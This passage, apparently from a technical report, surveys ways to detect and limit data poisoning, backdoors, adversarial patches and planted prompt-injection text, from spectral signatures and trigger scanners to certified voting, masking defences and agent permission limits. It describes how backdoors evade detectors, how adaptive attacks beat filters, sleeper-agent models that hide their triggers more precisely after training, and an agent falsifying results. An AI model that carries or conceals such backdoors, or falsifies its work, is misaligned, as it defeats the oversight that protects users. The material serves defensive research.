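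Such an attack could be hard to recognise afterward. Cars and robots also misread their surroundings when no one is attacking them, so an investigator who finds only a wrong command in the logs may blame an ordinary error. Burbano and colleagues point out that an attacker could show the text on a screen and then delete it. Saved camera footage would be the best evidence, if investigators thought to check it for a sign.

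Criminals also have simpler options. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or take it down, which also works on human drivers and requires no knowledge of the software. A patch makes more sense for an attacker who wants to affect only automated vehicles, or who wants the sign to look intact to anyone who checks it.

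## Detecting poison, triggers and patches

An owner who suspects poisoning will probably start by running the model on many ordinary inputs and counting the failures. This can reveal untargeted poisoning, but a model with a backdoor can pass almost any such test.

### Random testing

Suppose a model fails on a share p of ordinary inputs. The chance that it passes n random tests in a row is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

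which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. This is the source of the 3/n rule used in the coding-assistant example. With 95% confidence, a million clean tests put the failure rate below three in a million.

The same formula gives the chance that a trigger will appear in the tests at all.

| How often the trigger occurs | Chance of appearing in a million tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
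| 1 in 10,000 prompts | Over 99.9% | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 63% | 3 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 300 million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 3 billion |

Attackers can easily choose a trigger rarer than any of these. There are about 2.8 trillion strings of eight lowercase letters and digits, so one picked at random will almost never appear in an ordinary prompt.

Other methods look for traces of an attack in the training data, the finished model or the inputs it receives. To judge them, we need both the detection rate (the share of attacks they find) and the false-alarm rate (the share of clean items they flag).

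### Filters on the training data

False alarms matter least at this stage, because a developer can usually discard some clean documents without harm. Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to plant a backdoor in their largest model, whose training text was equivalent to about 155 million documents of the same length. A filter could wrongly remove 1% of that text, or about 1.5 million documents, with little effect.

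The filter doesn't have to be perfect, either. A filter that caught 60% of the 250 poisoned documents would have left 100, and the attack failed with 100, so the filter would probably have stopped it. But an attacker who expected this could post 625 documents, and 250 would get through.

*Deduplication*, which removes repeated text, is one of the easiest filters to run, and many developers already use it to save computation. It works against poison made from a template, such as the same comment posted on thousands of pages. It would do little against the documents Souly and colleagues used, which began with different pieces of ordinary text and shared only a short trigger.

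Anomaly filters flag text that looks unlike the rest, for instance because its perplexity is unusually high. A perplexity filter would flag random tokens but probably miss ordinary technical prose, which was the kind of poison that worked best in the command-line agent experiments.

In 2018, Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry proposed a filter called *spectral signatures*, which uses the network's own reaction to its training data. It requires the whole training set and a network trained on it. For each class, such as all the pictures labelled "7", a program records the network's internal activity on each picture as a list of numbers, hᵢ. It then computes the average list, μ, and the direction in which the lists vary most, v. Each picture's score is

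scoreᵢ = ((hᵢ − μ) · v)²

The program discards the pictures with the highest scores and trains the network again.

Poisoned pictures get high scores because of how the network learned them. A patched 3 doesn't look like the other pictures in the "7" class, so the network can put it there only by reacting strongly to the patch. That reaction separates the poisoned pictures from the clean ones. If poisoned pictures make up a share ε of the class, and the averages of the two groups are a distance d apart, the separation adds

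ε(1 − ε)d²

to the variance along the line between them. When this is large enough, v points along that line. The poisoned pictures then lie furthest from the overall average, because they are the smaller group.

The original tests used small photographs and patch-like triggers, with poison making up 5% or 10% of a class. In most cases, the filter removed all or nearly all of the poison. The number of false alarms depends on how many pictures the owner expects to be poisoned, because the filter discards 1.5 times that number. If the owner correctly expects 5% of a class to be poisoned, the filter discards 7.5% of the class, and at least a third of the discarded pictures are clean.

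The method gets much weaker as ε falls. Let σ be the standard deviation of the clean data in its most variable direction. When ε is 5%, d has to be about 4.6σ for the poison to add as much variance in that direction as the clean data has. In the largest dataset that Souly and colleagues used, ε was about 0.00016%, so d would have to be about 790σ. Pre-training text also has no labels that would let a developer split it into small classes, where the poison would make up a larger share.

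Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, report poison that survived all 11 data-level defences they tested, including spectral signatures.

### Reconstructing a trigger from the weights

Someone who downloads a finished model usually can't examine its training data, so they have to look for a backdoor in the model itself. *Neural Cleanse*, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, searches for the smallest change that makes an image classifier give one particular label to every picture. For each label y, the program has to

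choose m and Δ to minimise Σ ℓ(y, f((1 − m) · x + m · Δ)) + λ|m|

where the sum is over a small set of clean pictures, x. Here f is the classifier, Δ is a pattern, and m is a mask that determines how much of each pixel the pattern replaces. The loss ℓ is low when the classifier gives the label y. The size of the mask is |m|, and λ controls how strongly the program prefers small masks.

Turning every digit into a "7" normally requires changing a lot of each picture on a clean network, but if the network has a backdoor for "7", Neural Cleanse only has to find something like the attacker's patch. Suppose the masks for the other nine digits each cover about 100 pixels, with a typical spread of 9, and the mask for "7" covers 10. The mask for "7" is then 10 spreads below the rest, since (100 − 10)/9 = 10. Neural Cleanse flags any label more than two spreads below. In the original tests, which covered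 two kinds of patch attack, it flagged all six backdoored networks and none of the clean ones.

This method can miss a backdoor whose faint trigger is spread over the whole picture, because its mask may not be unusually small. It can also flag a clean network, because some small patterns, such as the toaster patch, force a label even when nobody has tampered with the training. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) calls such weaknesses natural Trojans. An owner would still want to know about them, but they don't show that anyone attacked the model.

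TrojAI was a research programme that tested detectors for IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence services. Teams developed detectors on one set of models, and evaluators ran them on models the teams hadn't seen. Trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. Looking for statistical oddities in the weights was faster and worked best on small models, when the examiner had other models for comparison.

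The detectors often didn't work well on new models. The evaluators ran image-classifier detectors from three rounds of the contest, held between August 2020 and February 2021, on models from the other rounds. One team's detector did well in the round it was built for and poorly in the other two. Another team's later detectors generalised better. A published detection rate may therefore be of little use to an owner whose model differs from those tested.

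Reconstruction is also much harder for language models. Neural Cleanse runs one search per label, and a digit classifier has only ten labels. A language model may have over 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and the attacker's output can be many tokens long. Trying every five-token trigger would mean testing about 3 × 10²² combinations.

### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack*, a February 2026 paper by Microsoft researchers, describes a way to shorten this search. Its scanner extracts candidate triggers from the model in four steps.

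First, the scanner gives the model only the special markers that normally come before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Models often reproduce examples from their fine-tuning data when prompted this way, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean examples. Second, the scanner looks for text that recurs in the outputs.

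Third, it puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, p, and computes a score:

L(x) = average over p of [γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div]

Here x is the candidate, and γ, δ and ζ are weights. L_attn measures how much the model draws on the candidate when processing the rest of the prompt. It is low for a trigger, because a backdoored model tends to process the trigger separately. L_ent mainly measures the randomness of the output, which falls when a trigger forces a fixed answer. L_div is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores. Fourth, it tests whether any of them greatly changes what the model writes.

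The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and five of six that made it write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The researchers also ran two earlier methods. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's output instead of the trigger, and ICLScan tests how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from its prompt. The table gives detection rates for the fixed-sentence backdoors.

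| Model | Backdoored copies | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

(BAIT's rates fit totals of 7 and 13 models better than 6 and 12, so its test set may have been slightly different.)

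The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger. In the smallest Gemma models, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Other models were less sensitive, and an attacker could train a model not to respond to near misses. But even the Llama backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted responded to 7% of near misses and never to requests with no trigger. A scanner that came close would therefore have detected a difference.

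Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 21% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner whose first test panel was even smaller, with three backdoored models and five clean ones. A scanner that flags none of five clean models could still have a false-alarm rate of 45%. The paper also reports that an early version of its scanner raised a false alarm over a harmless tutorial on encoding text.

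False positives matter to a site that wants to scan every model it hosts. Suppose it has a million models and 100 of them contain a backdoor. A scanner that found 88% of the backdoors and wrongly flagged 1% of clean models would flag 88 backdoored models and about 10,000 clean ones. Microsoft's method has an advantage here because it produces a candidate trigger that a person can test.

Its detection rates probably don't apply to all backdoors, either. The researchers assumed that the attacker planted the backdoor through fine-tuning, so the results are little evidence about poison in pre-training data. Whoever runs the scanner also needs to know roughly what behaviour to look for. The search for triggers makes no assumption about the behaviour, but the last step used one test for repeated sentences and another for insecure code. A backdoor that made a model quietly favour one company's products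 would need its own test. An inductive backdoor, like the one based on the *Terminator* films, has no trigger in its training data for the scanner to extract.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs and may miss other kinds. The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer who uses a commercial model over the internet can't run it. Microsoft also hadn't tested it on models that take both images and text.

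*EntropyScan* (2026) describes a detector for those models that examines how a model spreads its attention over a picture. The detector found an average of 95% of the models poisoned by ShadowCast, an attack that makes a model describe one thing as another, with what the paper calls a negligible false-alarm rate. An older method, AC, found none of them, though it scored perfectly against a different attack.

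A customer without the model's files can only study its answers. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests feeding each answer back to the model as the next prompt, up to ten times, to see whether it will produce its own trigger. Across six models, 92% of the alarms were correct. On one model, though, the method flagged two of 20 clean prompts and found only one real trigger, so two of its three alarms were false.

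### Triggers that are ideas

A search for recurring text may miss a trigger that is a subject or a circumstance. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers when they already knew what the backdoor did. Their program searched for changes to a model's internal activity that would produce the bad behaviour, then compared those changes with known concepts. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

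Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, got better results by comparing the suspect model with one they assumed to be clean. They fine-tuned the clean model to copy the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The researchers then gave the suspect and the copy 518 groups of ten new prompts and ranked the groups by how much their internal activity differed between the two models.

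One suspect model quoted a villain from the Harry Potter books whenever a user sounded obsessed with the series. On prompts with the trigger, the difference was 204 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, and on prompts that almost matched the trigger it was 3.7. Another model took a political position only if the user asked about policy and claimed to work for the federal government. For that model, the two figures were much closer, at 7.0 and 3.7.

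An owner wouldn't have prompts with the exact trigger, so the ranking matters more. The researchers scored the ranking of the top ten groups from 0 to 1, where 1 means the groups most relevant to the backdoor came first. The Harry Potter model scored 0.74 and a model triggered by a fixed string scored 0.34, while a random order would score about 0.01. An owner who read the top ten groups would often get a good hint about the trigger.

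But the ranking doesn't show whether a model has a backdoor, because a clean model also has a top ten, and the ranking doesn't come with a false-alarm rate. The researchers also made sure the pool included a few subjects close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain such subjects. In the four backdoors they built themselves, the trigger appeared in about 5% of the training data, a much higher share than an outsider could easily poison.

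Microsoft's scanner assumes that backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples. Haselhorst and colleagues also tested this assumption on one of their backdoored models and found only weak evidence of memorisation. They could strengthen that evidence with their own method, so a model's owner may do best to use both.

### Probes on internal activity

A *probe* is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to estimate whether the model is about to misbehave. It doesn't reveal the trigger in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that finding a trigger is a different problem from noticing when a model acts on it.

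*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a probe that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for the "sleeper agent" models that Hubinger and colleagues had trained. They recorded the model's activity on simple pairs of opposite statements, such as "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether it was doing something dangerous. The average difference between the two sides of the pairs gave a direction, u. For a new input x, the probe's score is

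h(x) · u

where h(x) is the model's activity at the last token of the input. The pairs contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, but the score separated inputs that would set off the backdoor from those that wouldn't.

The probe's AUROC was above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random good one, so guessing gives 50% and a perfect probe gives 100%. But the probe was tested only on models that the same company had built with obvious backdoors. A different model might represent its misbehaviour differently, and an attacker who knew about the probe could train a model to evade it.

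A detector with a high AUROC can also miss many cases when it is set to raise few false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for dishonest behaviour in AI agents, such as falsifying results. This is a different problem from detecting backdoors, but the same statistics apply. The researchers replayed records of a Gemini agent's work through an open-weight model and applied the probe to that model's activity. The probe's AUROC was 97.9%, but it caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification when set to flag 2% of neutral steps, and only 18.9% when set to flag 1%.

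Even a 1% false-alarm rate is far too high for a busy system. On the hypothetical coding assistant, a probe that wrongly flagged 1% of requests would raise about 4 million false alarms a day. Even if it caught all 400 insecure suggestions, only about one alarm in 10,000 would be real.

Researchers have also looked for triggers with sparse autoencoders, the kind of tool that found the "toxic persona" feature. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that, in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, some features almost perfectly distinguished prompts with a trigger from prompts without one. The researchers knew the triggers and could compare the two kinds of prompt directly. Reese and colleagues report that when evaluators in the TrojAI programme trained autoencoders on a smaller backdoored model without aiming them at the trigger, they couldn't show that any feature represented it. The features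 changed just as much in response to a harmless control word as to the trigger.

### Checking inputs as they arrive

An owner can also examine the inputs instead of the model. STRIP, which Yansong Gao and colleagues described in 2019, does this for image classifiers. It blends each picture with several others and checks how the classifier labels each blend. An ordinary picture gets different labels as the blend changes, but a picture with a strong trigger keeps getting the attacker's label. STRIP needs only the classifier's outputs. In tests on classifiers for small images, it missed fewer than 1% of pictures with triggers when set to reject 1% of clean ones.

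The same check might catch some adversarial patches, since their designers optimise them to work on any background. Other detectors look for the patch itself. Jedi, from a 2023 paper by Bilel Tarchoun and colleagues, searches for areas with unusually high entropy, because optimised patches tend to have busier patterns than natural scenes. It found about 90% of patches on average across several test sets. An attacker who knew about the detector could try to design a smoother patch. Signs with written instructions for a robot may evade it without any special design, because they can look like ordinary signs.

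False alarms are harder to tolerate in a moving vehicle. If a camera takes 20 frames per second and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, it will raise a false alarm every five seconds on average. The car could wait for several suspicious frames in a row before reacting, but consecutive frames look alike, so a harmless billboard that sets off the detector once will probably do so repeatedly. Waiting also gives a real patch more time to work.

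ONION, a text filter from 2021, deletes words that make a sentence much less probable. This should remove a trigger that is a rare string, but not one made of ordinary words, such as a company's name in a file path. The filter examines only the input, so it works even when the owner can't see inside the model.

Planted text is harder to filter because it can look like any other text. Some companies use a separate language model or classifier to look for hidden instructions in documents. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences against planted text and other harmful prompts, including several filters of this kind. For most of the defences, the reported success rate of attacks had been close to zero, but the original tests had mainly used fixed attacks that ignored the defence. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence,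 the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Many backdoor detectors have also been tested mainly with fixed attacks, so their reported detection rates are probably too high for an attacker who knows which detector the owner uses.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors can't catch every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors produce a model that no efficient test can tell from a clean one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. An efficient test is one whose running time grows only moderately with the size of the problem.

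They gave two main constructions. The first works on any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify. The attacker adds a check to the model:

output = the attacker's choice if x contains a valid signature, and f(x) otherwise

where f is the original model. The attacker can slightly alter any input so that it contains a valid signature. Someone who can only send the model inputs would have to forge a signature to see any difference. For a scheme with 128-bit security, this would take about 3 × 10³⁸ attempts, or 10 billion billion years at a trillion attempts per second. This proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which nearly everyone who uses the internet also relies on. It doesn't cover an examiner who can inspect the model's files, where the signature check might be visible.

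The second construction can hide a backdoor even from someone with the full weights and training data. It applies to a narrower kind of learning, in which the program generates many random features and then learns only how to combine them. The attacker draws the features from a rigged distribution that no efficient test can distinguish from random, and otherwise follows the prescribed training algorithm. The proof that this backdoor is undetectable assumes that a mathematical problem closely related to ones used in modern encryption is hard to solve. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* doesn't prove the same for the way developers train large language models.

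In both cases, the attacker controls the training or its random numbers. A dishonest company that trains models for others could do this, but someone who posts poisoned comments on the web could not. An owner can prevent both attacks by training the model with trusted code and their own random numbers. The result also doesn't rule out a defence that neutralises a backdoor without detecting it.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* proves a more encouraging result for ordinary poisoning. It considers attacks in which the secret rule for recognising a trigger enters training only through the labels on poisoned examples. The attacker's training run has to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could repeat the procedure and learn it too. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

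Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, neither side did better than chance.

This proof assumes that the defender has the model's weights and a representative set of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor. A defender who has found no triggers has no examples of inputs that set it off, and may not get any until someone has used the backdoor. The proof also does not cover attackers who design the poisoned inputs around a secret key or write the backdoor directly into the weights.

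## Limiting the damage

Even a good detector misses some attacks, so a model's owner also needs defences that limit the harm from undetected ones. A *certified defence* comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the output. Other defences repair the model or restrict what it can affect.

### Voting over parts of the data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposes a certified defence against poisoning that doesn't require identifying the poisoned examples. The developer splits the training data into k parts, trains a separate model on each, and has the models vote on every input. A hash of each example determines its part. Because the hash depends only on that example, adding a poisoned one affects a single part without moving any other examples, so it can change at most one vote.

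Let n₁ be the number of votes for the winning label and n₂ the number for the runner-up. A poisoned example does the most damage by moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up, which shortens the lead by two. Apart from a small correction for ties, the result therefore withstands r poisoned examples as long as

r ≤ (n₁ − n₂) / 2

For instance, if 51 models vote 41 to 10, 15 poisoned examples could at worst change the vote to 26 to 25. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes the example from one part of the training data and may add the new version to another.

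The table gives results for three sets of pictures. The last column shows how many examples could be added or deleted while at least half the test pictures kept the correct label.

| Pictures | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Examples withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
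| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| Small photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Small photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

More models make a larger lead in the vote possible, but each model has less data to learn from. Digits are so easy to recognize that 20 pictures per model were enough for a useful vote. With photographs, going from 50 models to 250 reduced both the accuracy and the protection.

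Better methods may not improve much on voting. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least n clean examples to answer accurately, a dataset of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If that is right, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Researchers have improved the constant, for example by using each part of the data to train several models (*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, 2022). *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) reports that a more exact analysis can give stronger guarantees when the data is split into only a few parts, but its proof covers only attacks that change labels.

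Voting also protects against backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds one condition, that the trigger must not be one that also works on models trained without poison, as the toaster patch did. The owner can check the protection while the system is in use. If an answer wins by 2r votes or more, removing any r examples from the training data would not have changed it (again ignoring ties), so r poisoned examples can't be responsible for it.

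### 250 documents and 500 models

Suppose a developer wants this guarantee to hold against 250 poisoned documents, the number that gave a 13-billion-parameter model a backdoor. In the worst case, each document changes a different model's vote. The winning answer then needs a lead of about 500 votes, so the developer needs about 500 models even if they all agree.

Splitting that model's 260 billion training tokens into 500 parts leaves 520 million tokens for each. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, far too small to be a useful chatbot. The developer could instead train 500 large models, one on each part, for about the same total cost as training one model on all the data. But each would be badly undertrained, and every answer would take 500 times as much computation. Language models' predictions of what comes next are also seldom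 unanimous, so more than 500 parts would be needed in practice.

A vote among far fewer models can still help in practice, though without the proof. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes a test on OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The attack manipulated 10% of the data on which of two answers people prefer, to get a chosen subject into the model's answers. With a single model, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time when the subject was Trump and 24.3% when it was Starbucks. With 20 models voting on each token, those rates fell to 1.49% and 1.56%. The proof can't explain this drop, because it covers at most ten poisoned examples when 20 models vote.

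One likely reason is that each model received only a twentieth of the poison. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data, and that 100 documents were too few. Three models trained on separate thirds of the data would each get about 83 of the 250 documents, so perhaps none of them would learn the backdoor. The attacker could respond by posting three times as many documents. The owner would also have to run three models, each trained on less data, though that is more realistic than running 500.

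### Hiding parts of the picture

Certified defences against patches apply a similar idea to the input. The owner doesn't know where the patch is, but can hide each area of the picture in turn, so that at least one of the resulting views must exclude the patch.

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) arranges square masks in a grid. If the patch is p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, masks p + s − 1 pixels wide ensure that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is. In a picture 224 pixels square, with a patch 32 pixels wide (about 2% of its area), 36 masks are enough if each is 64 pixels wide.

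The program classifies the picture with a mask in each of 36 positions. If all 36 answers agree, it accepts that answer. If they don't, it takes each masked picture whose answer differs from the majority and tries a second mask in each of the 36 positions. If that picture's answer never changes, the program accepts it. If no picture passes this test, the program uses the majority answer.

The proof requires the classifier to get the clean picture right under every pair of masks, including the same mask twice, which makes 666 combinations. When that condition holds, no patch within the size limit can cause an error:

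- At least one mask hides the whole patch, and that view gives the right answer. The first round therefore can't agree on a wrong one.
- If a dissenting view gives a wrong answer, one of the second masks will hide the patch and restore the right one. The answer changes, so the program rejects that view.
- If the majority is wrong, the view that hides the patch is a dissenter. Its answer stays right under every second mask, so the program accepts it.

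On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 kinds of object, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean pictures correctly, about one percentage point below the same classifier without it. Its certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the picture was 62.1%, which means that even an attacker who knows everything about the defence can't push accuracy on those test pictures any lower, provided the patch stays within that limit.

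That limit matters because an attacker can print a bigger patch. With a patch covering a quarter of the picture, certified accuracy was 20.5%. On a sample of 500 pictures, certified accuracy was also lower with two patches of 1% each (45.8%) than with one patch of 2% (63.2%).

The defence is also slow, taking 672 milliseconds per picture when it processes them one at a time. A car at 30 mph covers nine metres in that time. A version with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds, but its certified accuracy was only 44.3%. Xiang and colleagues suggest running the masked views in parallel on several chips, or checking only some frames of a video.

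### Traffic signs and live pictures

Road signs are harder to protect than ordinary objects. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied PatchCleanser to two classifiers of German road signs and could certify only 1.7% and 4.8% of the pictures. One mask can hide all the digits on a speed limit sign, which makes 30, 50 and 80 look the same. With the first classifier, none of the 651 speed limit signs in the test could be certified.

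They then trained the classifiers on signs with pairs of masks on them, so that the classifiers learned to use whatever remained visible. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% and 60.0%, while accuracy on clean signs with the defence running fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points. Against actual patches, the better classifier was right 85.7% of the time. With ordinary training, the defence had lowered this accuracy from 76.6% to 74.6%, because the classifier often failed on the masked views. The patches existed only in the image files, and the attack that made them took no account of the defence. The certified figures don't depend on how the patches were made.

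PatchCleanser's certificate also needs a clean picture and its correct label. A test set has both, but a sign in front of a car may already have a patch on it, and nobody has labelled it. The car's owner may know that 60% of test signs are safe but still can't tell whether this one is.

In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) use up to four masks at once to certify a picture that may already contain one patch. They attacked 500 ImageNet pictures with patches covering about 2% of each. Among the pictures that fooled the undefended classifier, MRCert recovered and certified the correct label for 24.8%, while PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, certified none. On clean pictures, MRCert's certified accuracy was 39.5%, lower than PatchCURE's 53.4%. Certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds each.

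*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, 75.5% on ImageNet with a 2% patch, from a single round of masking. A fixed number of masks, k, cover each possible patch. When the masked views disagree, the program accepts a label that appears exactly k times. The paper's four theorems show that the masks cover the patch often enough. They don't rule out an attacker making a wrong label appear exactly k times in the views where the patch is visible, so an owner needs a further proof before relying on the 75.5%.

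When the masked views disagree, an older defence, Minority Reports, only raises an alarm. Guaranteeing an alarm is easier to prove, and Xiang and colleagues measured certified accuracy of 74.3% for this defence. But an attacker can set off the alarm on purpose, so anyone with a printed patch can stop a vehicle that halts whenever its alarm sounds.

All these defences protect a classifier that gives one label per picture, and they offer no guarantee for a robot that treats a written sign as an instruction.

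### Repairing a model

An owner who has found or strongly suspects an attack can try to remove its effects. Repairs differ mainly in how much the owner has to know.

| Repair | What the owner needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More training on clean data | Trusted data | May never touch a backdoor whose trigger is absent |
| Training against the trigger | The trigger, or something close to it | Leaves any other backdoors in place |
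| Unlearning | A list of the poisoned examples | Current methods leave much of the effect |
| Rollback | A copy saved before the poison went in | No such copy exists if the poison was there from the start |
| Retraining | Cleaned data and the full cost of training | Puts back any poison the owner missed |

Further training on clean data is the easiest defense to try, and it weakens some backdoors. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes one study in which it worked quite well, but cites another showing that it doesn't always protect the model. The review also mentions putting a few correct examples of the task in the prompt, which takes less compute. This improved performance against some attacks on fine-tuning, but it leaves the weights unchanged.

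*Unlearning* means removing the influence of particular training examples from a model without retraining it from scratch. Martin Pawelczyk and colleagues tested several practical methods on image classifiers and language models in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024). The methods failed to remove the effects of several kinds of poisoning, even with a fairly large computing budget.

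Rollback can undo poisoned fine-tuning, but if poison is scattered through the pre-training data, there is no clean copy to return to and the owner has to retrain the model. Retraining takes less compute if the owner has split the data into parts, trained a separate model on each, and had the models vote on the output. If the owner then finds poison in three of 50 parts, only three of the 50 models need replacing.

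It is hard to show that a repair has worked. An owner who knows the trigger can test for it directly, and finding no failures in 30,000 varied prompts containing the trigger would put the failure rate below about 1 in 10,000 for prompts of those kinds. A model can pass the test and still misbehave on other kinds of prompt, as GPT-4o did when asked for Python formatting.

Training can even make a backdoor harder to find. When Hubinger and colleagues trained their "sleeper agent" models on prompts that had provoked the bad behaviour without the real trigger, the models learned to recognise the trigger more precisely. They then behaved well on those prompts but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

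If the trigger is unknown, the best evidence that a backdoor is gone is a record showing that the current weights were never trained on the poisoned data. Only rolling back the model and retraining it can provide that evidence, and only if the owner knows which data was poisoned.

### Keeping records of the data

In May 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *AI Data Security* with the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance advises organisations to get data from reliable sources and record its *provenance*, meaning where it came from and who has changed it. It also recommends checking hashes when data is stored or moved, requiring digital signatures on revisions, and limiting who can edit the data. The agencies discuss both web attacks that Carlini and colleagues described, which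 involve buying expired domains and timing edits for a snapshot. The advice is voluntary, and the document doesn't measure how much poisoning it would prevent.

Hashes and signatures can't show that the original file was free of poisoned data, though, since a dishonest contractor can sign poisoned examples too.

Good records are most useful after something goes wrong. Suppose a developer learns that one contractor out of 100 was planting bad answers. If the records link each answer to its writer and each version of the model to its data, the developer can delete that contractor's work, go back to the last version trained without it and fine-tune again. Without those links, the whole fine-tuning set and everything the model learned from it are suspect.

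### Restricting what the system is used for

An owner can also switch off the tasks that are in doubt. This works even if the model can't be repaired, but it can be very wasteful. In the coding-assistant example, turning off all database work would block 200,000 requests for every insecure suggestion it prevented.

Restricting inputs may be less disruptive. If an agent reads only pages that the company has approved, planted text on the open web can't reach it, although an attacker might still get text onto an approved page. The company can also let the system keep working but require a check before its output takes effect, such as a security scan before new code goes live.

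For a vehicle or vessel, other sensors can provide the check. The Plymouth researchers tested their combination of cameras, radar and ships' radio reports in trials at sea, as a tool for human operators who control a vessel from shore. Walter and colleagues also report that, in the best cases, the system removed 100% of the error added by successful attacks that faked a sensor's signal. It gives each detected object a confidence score that takes possible attacks into account, so an operator can treat a doubtful ship with caution instead of having to accept or ignore it. However, sensors protect each other only if they fail for different reasons, and the same patch could fool two cameras running similar software.

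### Limiting an agent's permissions

This kind of restriction is especially valuable for agents, because most of the harm they can do comes through their tools. Suppose, using invented figures, that an email assistant handles 10,000 requests a day. It reads planted text in 1% of them and obeys that text 5% of the time, so attackers take control of five requests a day. The company tolerates one harmful failure in 10,000 requests, or one a day. A full mailbox holds 20,000 emails, a single conversation holds ten, and users who have to approve outgoing messages miss one bad message in ten.

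| What the assistant may do | Requests under attackers' control | Harmful failures | Emails exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole mailbox and send to anyone | 5 a day | 5 a day | 100,000 a day |
| Read one conversation and send to anyone | 5 a day | 5 a day | 50 a day |
| Read one conversation and send only with approval | 5 a day | 0.5 a day | 5 a day |

The model is equally vulnerable in all three cases. Limiting what it can read reduces the damage from each failure by a factor of 2,000, and requiring users to approve each message brings the failure rate within the company's tolerance. But the restricted assistant can't answer questions about old emails, and users who approve dozens of messages a day may stop reading them.

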